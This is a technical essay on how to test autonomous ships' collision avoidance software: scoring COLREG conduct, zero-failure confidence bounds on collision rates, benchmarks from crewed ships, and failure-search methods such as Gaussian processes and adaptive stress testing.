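If the target ship comes from port instead, the own ship is the stand-on vessel. Rule 17 first requires it to keep its course and speed, then permits it to act, and finally requires it to act. U.S. Coast Guard (1973) explained to mariners that the new rules would let the stand-on vessel act somewhat earlier than the old ones did, but Rule 17 does not specify a time or distance at which the vessel may or must act.

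According to Woerner and colleagues, courts have repeatedly found a stand-on ship partly to blame, usually 25%, when it failed to manoeuvre before a collision. The tester therefore has to choose when, between ten minutes and one minute before a possible collision, holding a steady course changes from correct conduct to a fault.

Pedersen and colleagues base their limits on time, drawing rings around the own ship where a target ship on a collision course would be seven, five and two minutes before impact. While the target ship is outside the seven-minute ring, the own ship must keep its course and speed. It may act once the target ship is inside that ring, and must act once the target ship is inside the five-minute ring. The target ship should never enter the two-minute ring. For a target ship that closes slowly from behind, these rings shrink almost to nothing, so the researchers add circles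 based on the target ship's size. They present the times as examples that a tester should adapt to the ship and the waters.

In the crossing from port, with both ships at 10 knots, the seven-, five- and two-minute rings lie 1.65, 1.18 and 0.47 miles away along the target ship's approach. If the target ship never gives way, the own ship will pass it at 0.82 miles by turning 60 degrees to starboard at the seven-minute ring, or at 0.59 miles by making the same turn at the five-minute ring. These passing distances assume an instant turn, so a heavy ship would pass closer. Salter's bulk carrier cannot complete even a 90-degree emergency turn in two minutes.

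Pedersen and colleagues derive a formula from the rings that uses only the outer and inner ones. The own ship must not change course or speed while the target ship is outside the outer ring, and the target ship must stay out of the inner ring. An own ship that does nothing at five minutes but turns at four would satisfy the formula if it still kept the target ship out of the inner ring. The duty to act therefore affects the score only through the resulting distance between the ships.

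When the target ship breaks the rules, MAXCMAS instead waits for half its set limit and then makes a large turn or stops. With a limit of 12 minutes, it would presumably act with about six minutes left. That is permitted under the example rings, but a tester who put the outer ring at five minutes would record a breach of Rule 17. Salter also reports that human officers sailing alongside MAXCMAS in the simulator tended to alter course earlier than the software, so a strict setting might fail the people whose conduct it is meant to represent.

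Woerner and colleagues penalise a stand-on ship for changing course by more than 2 degrees, with the penalty reaching its maximum of 50% at 30 degrees. They waive it once the ship is "in extremis", meaning in imminent danger of collision, but do not define when that begins. Courts also do not take "course and speed" literally, so a stand-on ship may slow down to pick up a pilot if that is part of its normal navigation. A program that uses only the ships' tracks could mark this lawful change as a violation.

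### Conduct and safety

Conduct in a run can be good or bad, and the run can end with or without a collision, which gives four cases. In all but one of the examples below, the target ship comes from starboard, so the own ship must give way.

| | No collision | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conduct | With 12 minutes left, the own ship turns 40 degrees to starboard and passes 0.97 miles behind the target ship. | A target ship that has been overtaking at a safe distance swings into the own ship's side. The own ship takes the best action still open to it, but too little time remains. |
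| Rule broken | The own ship holds on and crosses the target ship's bow. The target ship's officer sees this and slows down. | The own ship holds on and crosses the target ship's bow. Nobody on the target ship is looking out. |

The own ship does the same thing in both cases in the bottom row. A tester who counts only collisions would pass one run and fail the other, although only the other crew's actions differ. That tester would also fail the own ship for a collision it could not prevent, which the conduct score would rightly excuse. But such collisions still cause damage, and a vessel that often ends up in them is not safe, however correctly it behaves.

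Test tools are therefore more useful when they record conduct and collision separately. Tengesdal and Johansen's *Simulation Framework and Software Environment for Evaluating Automatic Ship Collision Avoidance Algorithms* computes scores for safety and for compliance with the COLREG, and can include the danger of running aground. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) has one measure for giving way, one for standing on and one for collision. The collision measure is the highest relative speed at impact, which is about 14 knots in the invented crossing if neither ship acts. Recording the speed distinguishes a minor collision at 2 knots from a severe one at 14.

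Conduct is a property of a single run, so a tester can read it from one log. Safety is a property of the rate of harm over all encounters, which depends on the operational profile:

collision rate = Σ (share of encounters of kind i) × (probability that kind i ends in a collision)

Good conduct makes a vessel safer only to the extent that it prevents collisions, so a vessel with better conduct can still collide more often. Suppose prototype C follows the rules almost perfectly but reacts badly to target ships that break them. Such ships appear in 2% of its encounters, and C collides in one of every 200 of these, or once in 10,000 encounters overall. Prototype D turns only 10 degrees in every fifth encounter where it must give way, too little for other ships to notice easily. But because it starts its turns very early, it collides only once in 50,000 encounters, one-fifth as often as C, despite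 its worse conduct.

### One set of runs, three pass marks

The next table has six runs of the crossing from starboard. In each, the target ship holds its course and the own ship turns once to starboard. The last three columns apply different minimum distances to the same logs.

| Turn | Minutes left at the turn | Closest distance (miles) | Minimum 0.3 | Minimum 0.5 | Minimum 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
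| 20° | 12 | 0.49 | pass | fail | fail |
| 30° | 12 | 0.73 | pass | pass | pass |
| 60° | 12 | 1.41 | pass | pass | pass |
| 40° | 8 | 0.64 | pass | pass | fail |
| 60° | 5 | 0.59 | pass | pass | fail |
| 30° | 6 | 0.37 | pass | fail | fail |

The software passes all six runs with a limit of 0.3 miles, four with 0.5 and two with 0.7. If the tester keeps the 0.5-mile limit but also requires the own ship to act with at least 10 minutes left, the software passes two. None of the runs ends in a collision, and the ship's behaviour is the same under every criterion.

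The limit belongs in the test plan before the first run, because a developer who sets it after seeing the logs can make the series failure-free by choosing 0.3 miles. Publishing the closest distance for each run as well as the verdict would let a port authority apply its own limit. No single limit suits all waters, since a distance that is routine in a harbour would alarm an officer in the open sea. MAXCMAS uses different limits for different ships, visibility and types of encounter. Woerner and colleagues point out that ships' masters also set several limits, and allow closer passes only with precautions such as extra officers on the bridge.

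### Conduct as evidence

The best reason to score conduct is that other mariners rely on it. Most ships avoid each other without speaking by radio, so an officer has to judge from another ship's turns what it will do. One large turn to starboard makes this clear, while several small ones may not. A ship that avoided every collision in simulation by sudden, unusual manoeuvres could cause accidents at sea because real crews would not know what to expect.

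Scoring conduct also matches what the law requires of the ship, and it yields information from every run. If 55 runs pass without a collision, counting collisions gives 55 identical results. Scoring conduct in the same runs might reveal 30 comfortable passes, 20 close ones and five late turns, which would help the developer see where to look for problems.

There is some evidence that following the COLREGs prevents collisions. Woerner's master's thesis, *COLREGS-Compliant Autonomous Collision Avoidance Using Multi-Objective Optimization with Interval Programming* (2014), compared a COLREG-based algorithm with a simpler one in fleets of small autonomous craft. The rule-following fleet had significantly fewer collisions and was almost as efficient. But every craft in that fleet followed the same rules, so the result does not show how much one ship gains by following them in traffic where others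 break them. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which COLREG violations were the largest contributing factor. This is consistent with violations being dangerous, but calculating how much a violation raises the risk would also require knowing how many harmless encounters included violations.

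The rules do not always settle which conduct is correct, even for two ships. If two ships converge slowly on nearly parallel courses, each may expect the other to give way, because the first believes it is being overtaken and the second believes they are crossing. Salter compares this with the 1970 collision of the Pacific Glory and the Allegro. Neither ship took decisive action until about a minute before impact, and their sterns struck as they turned away. A scoring program would have to assign the duties by some angle threshold, and one of the two ships would then pass only because of where that threshold was set.

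Scores can be odd when three ships are involved. Pedersen and colleagues ran the encounter mentioned earlier, in which the own ship must turn for a head-on ship and hold its course for another that crosses from port. When the own ship turned to starboard at once, it passed too close to the crossing ship and scored −1.0 on Rule 17. When it first turned a full circle and then went to starboard, all its scores were above zero, including a perfect 1.00 on Rule 17. The circle left more room, but an officer on the crossing ship, who expected the own ship to keep its course and speed, might not have considered the maneuver exemplary.

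Ranking the rules by priority helps only partly. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) puts emergency manoeuvres first and standing on last. Pedersen and colleagues object that the paper's reason for ranking standing on last could lead to a breach of Rule 13, because an overtaking ship's duty to keep clear continues even if the angle between the ships changes so that the meeting looks like a crossing.

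Experienced mariners also disagree. Salter remarks that six masters given one scenario can produce seven views of what to do. He sent colleagues a questionnaire, collated their replies and returned them to the group until it agreed on an action. A tester could set the criterion for each multi-ship encounter in the same way, though another panel might choose a different criterion.

Custom sometimes departs from the written rules too. Woerner and colleagues mention the "Law of Gross Tonnage", by which a small craft generally keeps out of the way of a large merchant ship even when the small craft has the right of way. A small autonomous vessel that kept its course and speed when meeting a container ship might score full marks for following the rules and still surprise the ship's crew.

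A perfect conduct score does not show how the vessel responds when other ships misbehave, unless some of the target ships in the test do so. Conduct scores, if reported with their thresholds, are the right evidence for the developer's first claim, that the prototype behaved acceptably in these 55 runs. To support a claim about the collision rate, the developer needs to count the runs that ended in harm.

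## What a number of passed encounters proves about the collision rate

The developer's 55 runs included no collisions. A series without collisions can only rule out collision rates so high that the series would probably have included one.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that an encounter ends in a collision. If each test encounter is drawn independently and at random from those the vessel will meet in service, the vessel passes one with probability 1 − p and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

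A vessel that collides in one of every 100 encounters has a 57.5% chance (0.99⁵⁵) of completing 55 encounters without a collision. At one collision in 1,000 encounters, the chance is 95%, and at one in ten it is 0.3%. The developer's record is therefore strong evidence against a rate of one in ten but almost no evidence against one in a hundred.

The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which a clean series would have only a 5% chance:

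(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For long series, this is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Clean runs | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Upper bound at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.46% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.046% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.015% |

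At 95% confidence, 55 passes let the tester rule out only collision rates above 5.3%, or about one collision in 19 encounters. The 95% means that a tester who always calculates the bound this way will set it below the true rate in at most 5% of test series. It does not mean that this vessel's rate has a 95% probability of being below 5.3%. That claim would also require a judgement about how plausible each rate was before the tests, and evidence for that judgement can sometimes shorten the testing.

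Nuclear engineers have used the same calculation for systems that act only on demand, as a collision avoidance system does when an encounter begins. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, says that about 4,600 failure-free demands are needed for 99% confidence that the failure probability is below one in 1,000, and 46,000 for one in 10,000. Engineers ran the larger test on the software that protects the reactor at Sizewell B, a British power station. Littlewood also gives the rule of thumb that after a period without failure, the chance of another failure-free period of the same length is about even. By this rule, the developer could expect roughly a 50% chance that the next 55 encounters would also be clean, provided they were drawn in the same way and nothing else was known about the prototype.

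Prototype B from the first section collides in one encounter in 200. If the tester drew 55 encounters at random from its traffic, B would have a 76% chance of passing them all. The tester would need about 600 random encounters for a 95% chance of seeing it collide at least once.

### How often crewed ships fail

IMO's code takes the conventional ship as its standard, so the developer needs to know how often crewed ships fail in comparable encounters. The usual measure is the causation probability, the share of would-be collisions that crews do not avoid. *Basic Modelling Principles for Prediction of Collision and Grounding Frequencies* (Friis-Hansen, 2007) sets out the theory behind IWRAP, a program for estimating how often ships collide or run aground in a waterway. IWRAP's default causation probabilities, per 10,000 would-be collisions, are 0.5 for head-on meetings, 1.1 for overtaking and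 1.3 for crossings. IALA, the international body for marine aids to navigation, owns the program and revised its guideline on using it (IALA, 2017) in June 2022.

The program first counts the pairs of ships that would collide if no crew took evasive action. Friis-Hansen works through a crossing where 10,000 ships a year sail north and 10,000 sail east, each 200 metres long and making 14.7 knots. The count for this crossing is about 198 pairs a year. If 1.3 in 10,000 of those pairs actually collide, there are 0.026 collisions a year, or one every 39 years.

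Researchers estimate the causation probability by dividing the number of recorded collisions by the calculated number of would-be collisions. MacDuff did this for the Dover Strait in 1974, and Fujii and colleagues applied a similar method to groundings in Japanese straits. Friis-Hansen took the program's defaults mainly from later observations by Fujii and Mizuki. In *Investigation on Marine Traffic in the Bisan Seto*, Matui, Fujii and Yamanouchi (1983) used the accidents of 1970 to 1981 in a busy Japanese strait. The table gives collisions per 10,000 would-be collisions.

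| Encounter | IWRAP default | Range given by Fujii and Mizuki | Bisan Seto, 1970–1981 | Dover Strait, without and with traffic separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 0.5 | 0.2 to 1.1 | 0.2 | 5.18 and 3.15 |
| Overtaking | 1.1 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 | no figure |
| Crossing | 1.3 | 0.6 to 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.11 and 0.95 |

The crossing estimates agree well, while the head-on estimates differ by a factor of about 25. The way researchers count would-be collisions probably explains part of the head-on difference. MacDuff and Fujii assumed that ships were spread at random across the waterway, and Friis-Hansen warns that a more realistic spread would change the causation probability. The number of would-be collisions does not depend on the spread in a crossing, but in a head-on meeting it depends heavily on how well the two streams keep to their own sides.

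The defaults also apply to fairly clear weather, with visibility below one kilometre for about 3% of the year. Fujii and Mizuki suggest doubling the causation probability where that share is between 3% and 10%, and multiplying it by eight where it is between 10% and 30%. IALA's *Probabilistic Collision and Grounding Analysis* describes the defaults as typical of well-regulated traffic in Japan and recommends larger values for Nordic waters. Fujii found lower collision probabilities for passenger ferries, which usually have two navigators on the bridge, than for ordinary merchant ships.

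The Bisan Seto accidents happened decades before ships carried AIS, so crews with modern equipment may do better. Friis-Hansen also modelled the bridges of two ships in an encounter as a network of linked probabilities, including visibility, radar use and the officer's workload. The model gives 0.90 failures in 10,000 encounters for two conventional ships, close to the 0.84 that Friis-Hansen derives from the observations by weighting the encounter types. It gives 0.3 for two ships equipped for a single officer to keep watch. If the model is right, today's benchmark could be as low as a third of the old one.

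More recently, Suyama, Kawashima and colleagues (2022) used shore radar in Tokyo Bay to include ships without AIS, and compared the resulting causation probability with the conventional values. The bay has 0.93 ships without AIS for every ship with it, according to a 2023 report by Japan's National Institute of Maritime, Port and Aviation Technology. Leaving these ships out can change the benchmark a lot, because the number of would-be collisions grows with the square of the traffic. If both groups sail in the same places in the same way, counting only AIS ships finds about one in 3.7 would-be collisions. Dividing the collisions of all ships by that count would make crews look about 3.7 times worse than they are.

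### What it takes to match the benchmark

A tester needs about 23,000 failure-free crossings, 27,000 overtakings and 60,000 head-on meetings to bring the 95% bound down to the default values. For crossings, the bound from 55 passes is about 400 times the default. These run counts assume that the simulated encounters and the benchmark measure the same thing, which is only roughly true.

The benchmark covers only encounters in which the hulls would touch if nobody acted, but test sets usually also include encounters that would end in a close pass. If only half of the test encounters would end in a collision without action, the equivalent benchmark per test encounter is half as large and the tester needs twice as many runs.

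The two rates also differ because the causation probability is the chance that neither of two crews acts in time. In many simulations the target ship holds its course whatever happens, so the own ship has to avoid every collision alone. Comparing its failure rate with the causation probability therefore judges it on a harder task than a crewed ship faces.

How much harder a test is against a passive target ship depends on whether two crews tend to fail together. Friis-Hansen cites a Danish study that multiplies the two ships' failure probabilities. If the probabilities are equal, each is the square root of 1.3 in 10,000, which is about 1.1%, or one failure in 88 encounters. On these assumptions, the tester would need about 260 clean runs to show that the vessel matches a crewed ship. If the two crews always failed together, the probability for one ship would be 1.3 in 10,000 and the tester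 would need 23,000 clean runs.

Collisions with fixed objects help to choose between these figures, because only one crew can prevent them. Fujii and Mizuki put the causation probability for such collisions at 1.9 in 10,000, far closer to 1.3 than to the 114 that independent crews would imply. Fog and darkness affect both ships in an encounter, which makes joint failures likely. But a bridge pier is easier to avoid than a moving ship, since it is charted and does not move. The single-ship benchmark is therefore very uncertain, and a developer who relies on the 260 should state the assumption behind it. Fifty-five passes are too few to meet even that lenient benchmark.

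### The chance that a good vessel passes

Suppose a port authority demands 30,000 clean runs, which would put the bound at one collision in 10,000 encounters. By construction, a vessel whose true rate is exactly one in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of passing. Better vessels often fail as well:

| True collision rate | Chance of 30,000 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% |
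| 1 in 50,000 | 55% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 280,000 | 90% |

A vessel has to be about 28 times better than the benchmark to have a 90% chance of passing. Prototype D from the previous section, which collides once in 50,000 encounters, would fail nearly half the time, although it is five times as good as the authority requires.

One collision in the series does not prove that the vessel exceeds the limit. With one collision in 30,000 runs, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate is about 1.6 in 10,000, compared with 1.0 in 10,000 if there are none. A tester can plan for this by allowing one collision in a longer series, which needs about 47,400 runs to show a rate below one in 10,000. A vessel whose true rate is a tenth of the limit then has a 92% chance of passing, compared with 74% in a series of 30,000 runs that allows no collisions.

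The tester has to choose the plan before seeing any results. Suppose a developer aims for 30,000 clean runs, has one collision, and only then switches to the longer plan. A vessel exactly at the limit would pass this procedure with a probability of 7.6%, so the confidence is 92.4% rather than 95%. Further changes of plan would lower it again.

### When the formula applies

The formula multiplies one unchanging probability by itself n times, which is correct only under certain conditions.

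The encounters must be random draws from the operational profile. If the tester draws them from a different mixture of encounters, p is the collision rate for that mixture. Littlewood says that nobody can test a program in one environment and use these models to predict its reliability in another.

The draws must also be independent. Many simulators return the same result whenever a scenario starts with the same values. A developer could run each of the 55 situations 546 times overnight and truthfully report 30,030 runs without a collision. The first table would give a bound of 0.01% for that many runs, but the repeats add no information. Runs that are similar but not identical have the same problem to a lesser degree.

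The software must stay the same throughout the test. Littlewood recommends treating a repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free runs since the repair, because a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removed. Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence from a pass, even if each attempt uses fresh random encounters. A version with a true collision rate of 5.3% has a 5% chance of completing 55 encounters without a collision, but if the developer submits 14 versions that are all this bad, there is a 51% chance that at least one will pass.

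Developers sometimes try to count test results from earlier versions by using a reliability growth model, which extrapolates the trend in failures as they repair faults. Littlewood shows how much testing this takes. In one command and control system, by the time testers had repaired 40 failures, they had run the software for 22 times the average time to the next failure. By the 130th failure, the ratio was 70. The model also assumes that the last repair worked, which is the assumption a safety assessor most needs to check.

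Finally, the pass mark must exclude every failure. If the simulated target ships compensate for half of the own ship's mistakes, the clean record limits only the rate of uncorrected mistakes. For 55 random encounters, the bound on the own ship's mistake rate would then be 10.6%, twice the figure in the table.

DNV's 55 situations meet none of the sampling conditions, because its researchers chose them by judgement. The developer therefore cannot claim even the 5.3% bound. A program that had memorised 55 manoeuvres and did nothing in any other encounter would also pass all 55 tests, so the passes alone are compatible with a collision rate close to 100% in other encounters that would end in collision if the vessel did nothing. We expect a much lower rate from serious software because we know how developers build it, not because it passed these tests.

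A tester can earn a bound without sampling all traffic in proportion. It takes random variants within each type of encounter, drawn as they occur in service, and the share wᵢ of each type in the operational profile. If type i has nᵢ runs and all of them are clean, the bound is approximately:

3 × the largest value of wᵢ / nᵢ

The largest value matters because, in the worst case that fits the data, all the failures occur in the type with the most traffic per test run. Suppose the tester runs 1,000 random variants of each of DNV's five single-ship types, and one type accounts for 60% of service encounters. The bound is 3 × 0.6 / 1,000 = 0.18%. Treating the 5,000 runs as one random sample would give 0.06%, which is too low by a factor of three.

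### A ship that passed every test

Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a program in simulation to follow a planned path and avoid obstacles. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties, and included a penalty that grew with the risk of collision. After about 4,000 training episodes, the program's collision rate was close to zero.

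The researchers then tested it in head-on meetings, crossings from starboard and crossings from port, and it behaved correctly in all 100 runs of each. By the formula, 100 failure-free runs give an upper bound of 3.0% for each situation, more than 200 times the default benchmark for crossings. Pooling all 300 runs lowers the bound to 1.0%, but only for traffic in which the three situations are equally common.

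Even the 3.0% applies only to a narrow group of encounters. The researchers varied the target ship's starting angle and course by no more than 5 degrees either way. They simulated a 1:70 model of a supply ship on a calm sea and did not include overtaking in these tests. If the variations were independent random draws, the result puts an upper limit on the failure rate within that 10-degree range in calm water, but not for a crossing at a different angle or in a strong wind. Larsen and colleagues write that nothing guarantees the same behaviour in more complex scenarios. They also ran the program in three environments built from AIS traffic and the terrain around Trondheim Fjord, but they describe example routes there instead of giving a success rate.

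### How long the testing takes

Aircraft engineers met the problem of long test series first, and in a more severe form. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993 by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. Ten copies would shorten the average wait to about 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies to 114 years. A failure-free test would have to run three times as long to show with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is no higher than one in a billion per flight.

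Butler and Finelli add that slow systems fare much better if a tester can run them quickly. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, and each is an opportunity to fail. A system with few inputs has few such opportunities in ten hours, so each input may fail with a higher probability and the tester needs fewer of them. With 0.1 seconds of testing per input, the expected time to the first failure falls as follows:

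| Inputs to the system | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

The researchers consider these figures optimistic. Slow systems usually need more computing time per input, and the tester also has to work out whether each answer was correct.

If one encounter counts as one input, a ship's collision avoidance system is closer to the slow end of this table. Its benchmark is far less demanding than one in a billion. If a simulator completes a 30-minute encounter in one second, 30,000 encounters take a little over eight hours. In real time they would take 625 days on one computer, or about six days on a hundred. Detailed simulations of radar and cameras may run no faster than real time, but the computing is still feasible. Obtaining encounters that represent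 the actual traffic is harder.

Driverless cars need larger numbers because much of their evidence comes from real roads, where most miles contain no danger. The standard calculation is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016). The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, its developer needs about 3 / (1.09 per 100 million) = 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

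Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has since published safety analyses covering well over 100 million driverless miles, and found that its cars were involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Injury crashes are common enough to count, so Waymo could compare the two rates instead of using the zero-failure bound. That comparison yields much more information than an absence of deaths. The miles accumulated over years in which a developer normally updates its software, so the finding describes a series of versions more than any single one.

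A ship's developer could hardly collect comparable evidence at sea. At the busy crossing in Friis-Hansen's example, each ship would meet another on a collision course about once in 50 passages, so the prototype would have to make more than a million passages to gather the 23,000 collision-free encounters needed for the crossing benchmark.

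## Searching for failures, and what it means to find none

A tester who wants to measure a collision rate needs encounters drawn at random from real traffic, but random sampling finds collisions slowly. If the prototype collides once in 10,000 encounters, the tester needs 10,000 runs on average to see a collision, and most of the others show only that the software can handle easy encounters. Falsification, a deliberate search for a scenario in which the system fails, can be much quicker. The tester uses the result of each run to choose the next one, moving towards the scenarios that the software handles worst.

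The search needs a number that falls as a run becomes more dangerous. The simplest is the smallest distance between the ships during the run, though the robustness score described earlier also works. Suppose the own ship passes a crossing target ship at 0.9 miles when the target's speed is 8 knots, at 0.7 miles when it is 10 knots, and at 0.5 miles when it is 12 knots. The distance shrinks as the speed rises, so the tester tries 14 knots next, even though no run has yet ended in a collision.

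Corso and colleagues note two weaknesses of robustness as a guide. It can change abruptly, and a quantity with large values, such as a distance in metres, can outweigh one with small values, such as an angle in radians.

### What a search can look for

Let x stand for everything that varies in a run, such as the target ships' movements, the wind and the sensor noise, and let p(x) be the probability of x in service. Corso and colleagues define three aims:

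1. Falsification: find any x for which the system fails.
2. Most-likely failure analysis: among all the failing x, find the one with the highest p(x).
3. Failure probability estimation: add up p(x) over all the failing x.

Falsification does not require the operational profile p(x), and the developer can replay the counterexample it finds to look for the cause. The other two aims depend on p(x), which testers have to build from traffic data or expert judgement. Only failure probability estimation gives a failure rate.

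Suppose a prototype collides in 32 separate situations. One arises in 5 of every 100,000 encounters, another in 1, and each of the remaining 30 in 2, so the collision rate is 66 in 100,000. A falsification search may return any of the 32. A search for the most likely failure returns the situation that arises in 5 of every 100,000 encounters. That situation causes only 8% of the collisions, so repairing it lowers the rate from 66 to 61 in 100,000.

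Searches also tend to stop exploring too early. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) identifies this as the main drawback of falsification, which usually converges on one failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. According to *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), a tester who estimates the failure probability also achieves the other two aims, because the runs used for the estimate include failures and the tester can pick out the most likely one.

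### Predicting the scenarios that nobody has run

Torben and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, designed a search that can also end with a positive verdict. They tested the collision avoidance system of a small high-speed vessel against three sets of requirements: keep a safe distance, complete the mission and comply with the COLREG. The method works as follows:

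1. The tester chooses which values to vary, the range of each, and a confidence level.
2. The program simulates some scenarios and computes a robustness score for each.
3. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats scores at nearby points as related, predicts the score of every untested scenario and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.
4. The program runs the next scenario where the predicted score is low or the uncertainty is high, and updates the model with the result.
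5. The search stops when a run violates the requirement, or when the model predicts at the chosen confidence that every scenario in the range meets it.

In some cases the program covered the whole range in a feasible time, and in others it found failures that the researchers think hand-made tests or brute force would have been unlikely to find.

They call the positive outcome "verification", but it is not formal verification, because the program has run only some of the scenarios and the model predicts the scores for the rest. The outcome therefore depends on the model's assumptions about how the score varies between tested scenarios.

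### A failure between two passes

An invented example with a single variable shows how much those assumptions matter. A tester varies the speed of a crossing target ship from 6 to 14 knots and keeps everything else fixed. The requirement is a score above zero. The tester assumes that scores average 0.40 with a standard deviation σ of 0.30, and that the correlation between the scores at two speeds x and x′ is

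exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ, the length scale, is 2 knots. Speeds 2 knots apart then have a correlation of 0.61. The program accepts a speed once the predicted score minus two standard deviations is above zero, which corresponds to a confidence of about 98% at that speed.

The first run, at 10 knots, scores 0.40. The uncertainty is now highest at the ends of the range, where the lower limit of the prediction is −0.19, so the program runs 6 knots and then 14. Both score 0.40. Midway between two tested speeds that lie d knots apart, the standard deviation of the prediction is

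σ × √(1 − 2u / (1 + u²)), with u = exp(−d² / 4ℓ²)

For d = 4 this is 0.18, so the lower limit at 8 and 12 knots is 0.40 − 0.36 = 0.04. The whole range meets the requirement after three runs.

Now suppose the vessel is prototype B, which loses track of crossing ships between 11.3 and 11.6 knots. B collides at every speed in that range and scores 0.40 at all others. The three runs missed the fault. If a cautious tester adds the other whole-number speeds, all nine runs pass. The model's standard deviation at 11.5 knots then falls to 0.013 or less, and its lower limit rises to about 0.37, even though B always collides at that speed.

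The calculation is correct, but the tester assumed that scores change gradually over a couple of knots, and B's score does not. With a length scale of 0.15 knots, the same stopping rule would have required about 26 evenly spaced runs, 0.32 knots apart, and at least one would very probably have hit the band. Letting the program estimate the length scale from the data would not have helped, because nine identical scores suggest a very smooth function.

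Sudden changes are likely in collision avoidance software because it chooses between distinct manoeuvres. Moving a target ship one degree further off the bow can turn a head-on meeting into a crossing and reverse the own ship's duties. A search that follows a falling score has the same difficulty with B, because the score is flat right up to the edge of the band and so doesn't indicate which direction to search.

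The number of variables matters as well. To be certain of hitting a band 0.3 knots wide somewhere between 6 and 14 knots, a tester needs 28 evenly spaced runs. If a fault appears only when several values fall within equally narrow bands, the number of runs multiplies:

| Values that must coincide | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28 |
| 2 | 784 |
| 3 | 21,952 |
| 6 | 482 million |

The Gaussian process keeps the number of runs manageable by assuming that such narrow faults do not exist. The verdict also applies only under the conditions that the tester holds fixed. In the example, a range of speeds found free of failures applies only to one bearing, one own-ship speed, one state of the weather and a target ship that never turns.

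### Steering the other ships towards a collision

In the speed example, the target ship follows a fixed plan. Adaptive stress testing instead lets a learning program control what happens during the run. The program earns a reward for causing a failure, and over many runs it learns which actions cause failures. An early use was to test a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions between aircraft.

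In the general scheme, the program receives a fixed reward if the run ends in a failure and a penalty equal to the miss distance if it doesn't, so closer misses are penalized less. At every step before the end, its reward is the logarithm of the probability of the move it chose, so unlikely moves reduce the total more. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failure earns the highest total reward. For example, three moves with a probability of 0.5 each reduce the total by 2.08, while one move with a probability of 0.01 reduces it by 4.61. If both lead to a collision, the three moves earn the higher total because their combined probability is 0.125 rather than 0.01.

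Sitorus and colleagues applied a version of this to ships. The ship under test has a deliberately simple collision avoidance system. When it detects a threat, it reduces to half throttle and turns to starboard by a fixed angle, and it can respond to only one target ship at a time. The researchers knew about this weakness beforehand, so the experiment also tests whether the search can exploit a known fault.

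The learning program steers two target ships by choosing waypoints, the points on a route that a ship heads for in turn. It may choose the first after 250 seconds and another each time the ship comes within 300 metres of its current waypoint, up to five per ship. Each new leg may turn at most 30 degrees from the last. Earlier maritime versions set the target ship's accelerations at fixed intervals, which could produce jerky and unrealistic tracks.

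The reward also replaces the general scheme's traffic-based probability with a penalty for large changes in steering angle, graded on a bell curve centred on zero, and a bonus for heading towards an interception. The program therefore looks for collisions that involve smooth steering. Real officers steer smoothly, but a collision is not likely in service just because the steering is smooth.

DNV's Ship Traffic Generator supplied 100 starting layouts. The researchers trained three kinds of learning program on them, five times each, for ten million steps. One training run took between five and eight days on 64 processor cores. The scores are the number of layouts, out of 100, in which the program caused a collision with the own ship:

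| Learning method | Average score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with memory of earlier observations | 66.8 | 64 and 69 |
| PPO without memory | 65.2 | 58 and 71 |
| SAC | 51.8 | 43 and 57 |

PPO and SAC are standard reinforcement learning methods. The researchers prefer the version of PPO with memory because the simulator reveals only part of its internal state. This version's lead of 1.6 points over plain PPO is small compared with the differences among plain PPO's five runs. The better argument for it is that its results varied less.

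A score of 67 means that a program controlling two target ships could cause a collision from two-thirds of the starting layouts. None of these scores is a collision rate, because the program is rewarded for steering the target ships at the own ship, which real crews rarely do. The target ships also have no collision avoidance system of their own. The researchers measured the scores on the layouts used for training, so scores on new layouts might be lower.

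A tester using only one method could have found no failure in three layouts where another method found one. In layout 66, plain PPO caused no collision, but the other two methods did. In layout 96, only SAC failed to cause one. In layout 77, the own ship was much faster than both target ships, and only SAC found the wide approach and sharp turn that led to a collision. In layouts 44 and 89, no method caused a collision because the target ships could not reach the own ship, so those results are not evidence of how good the collision avoidance system is.

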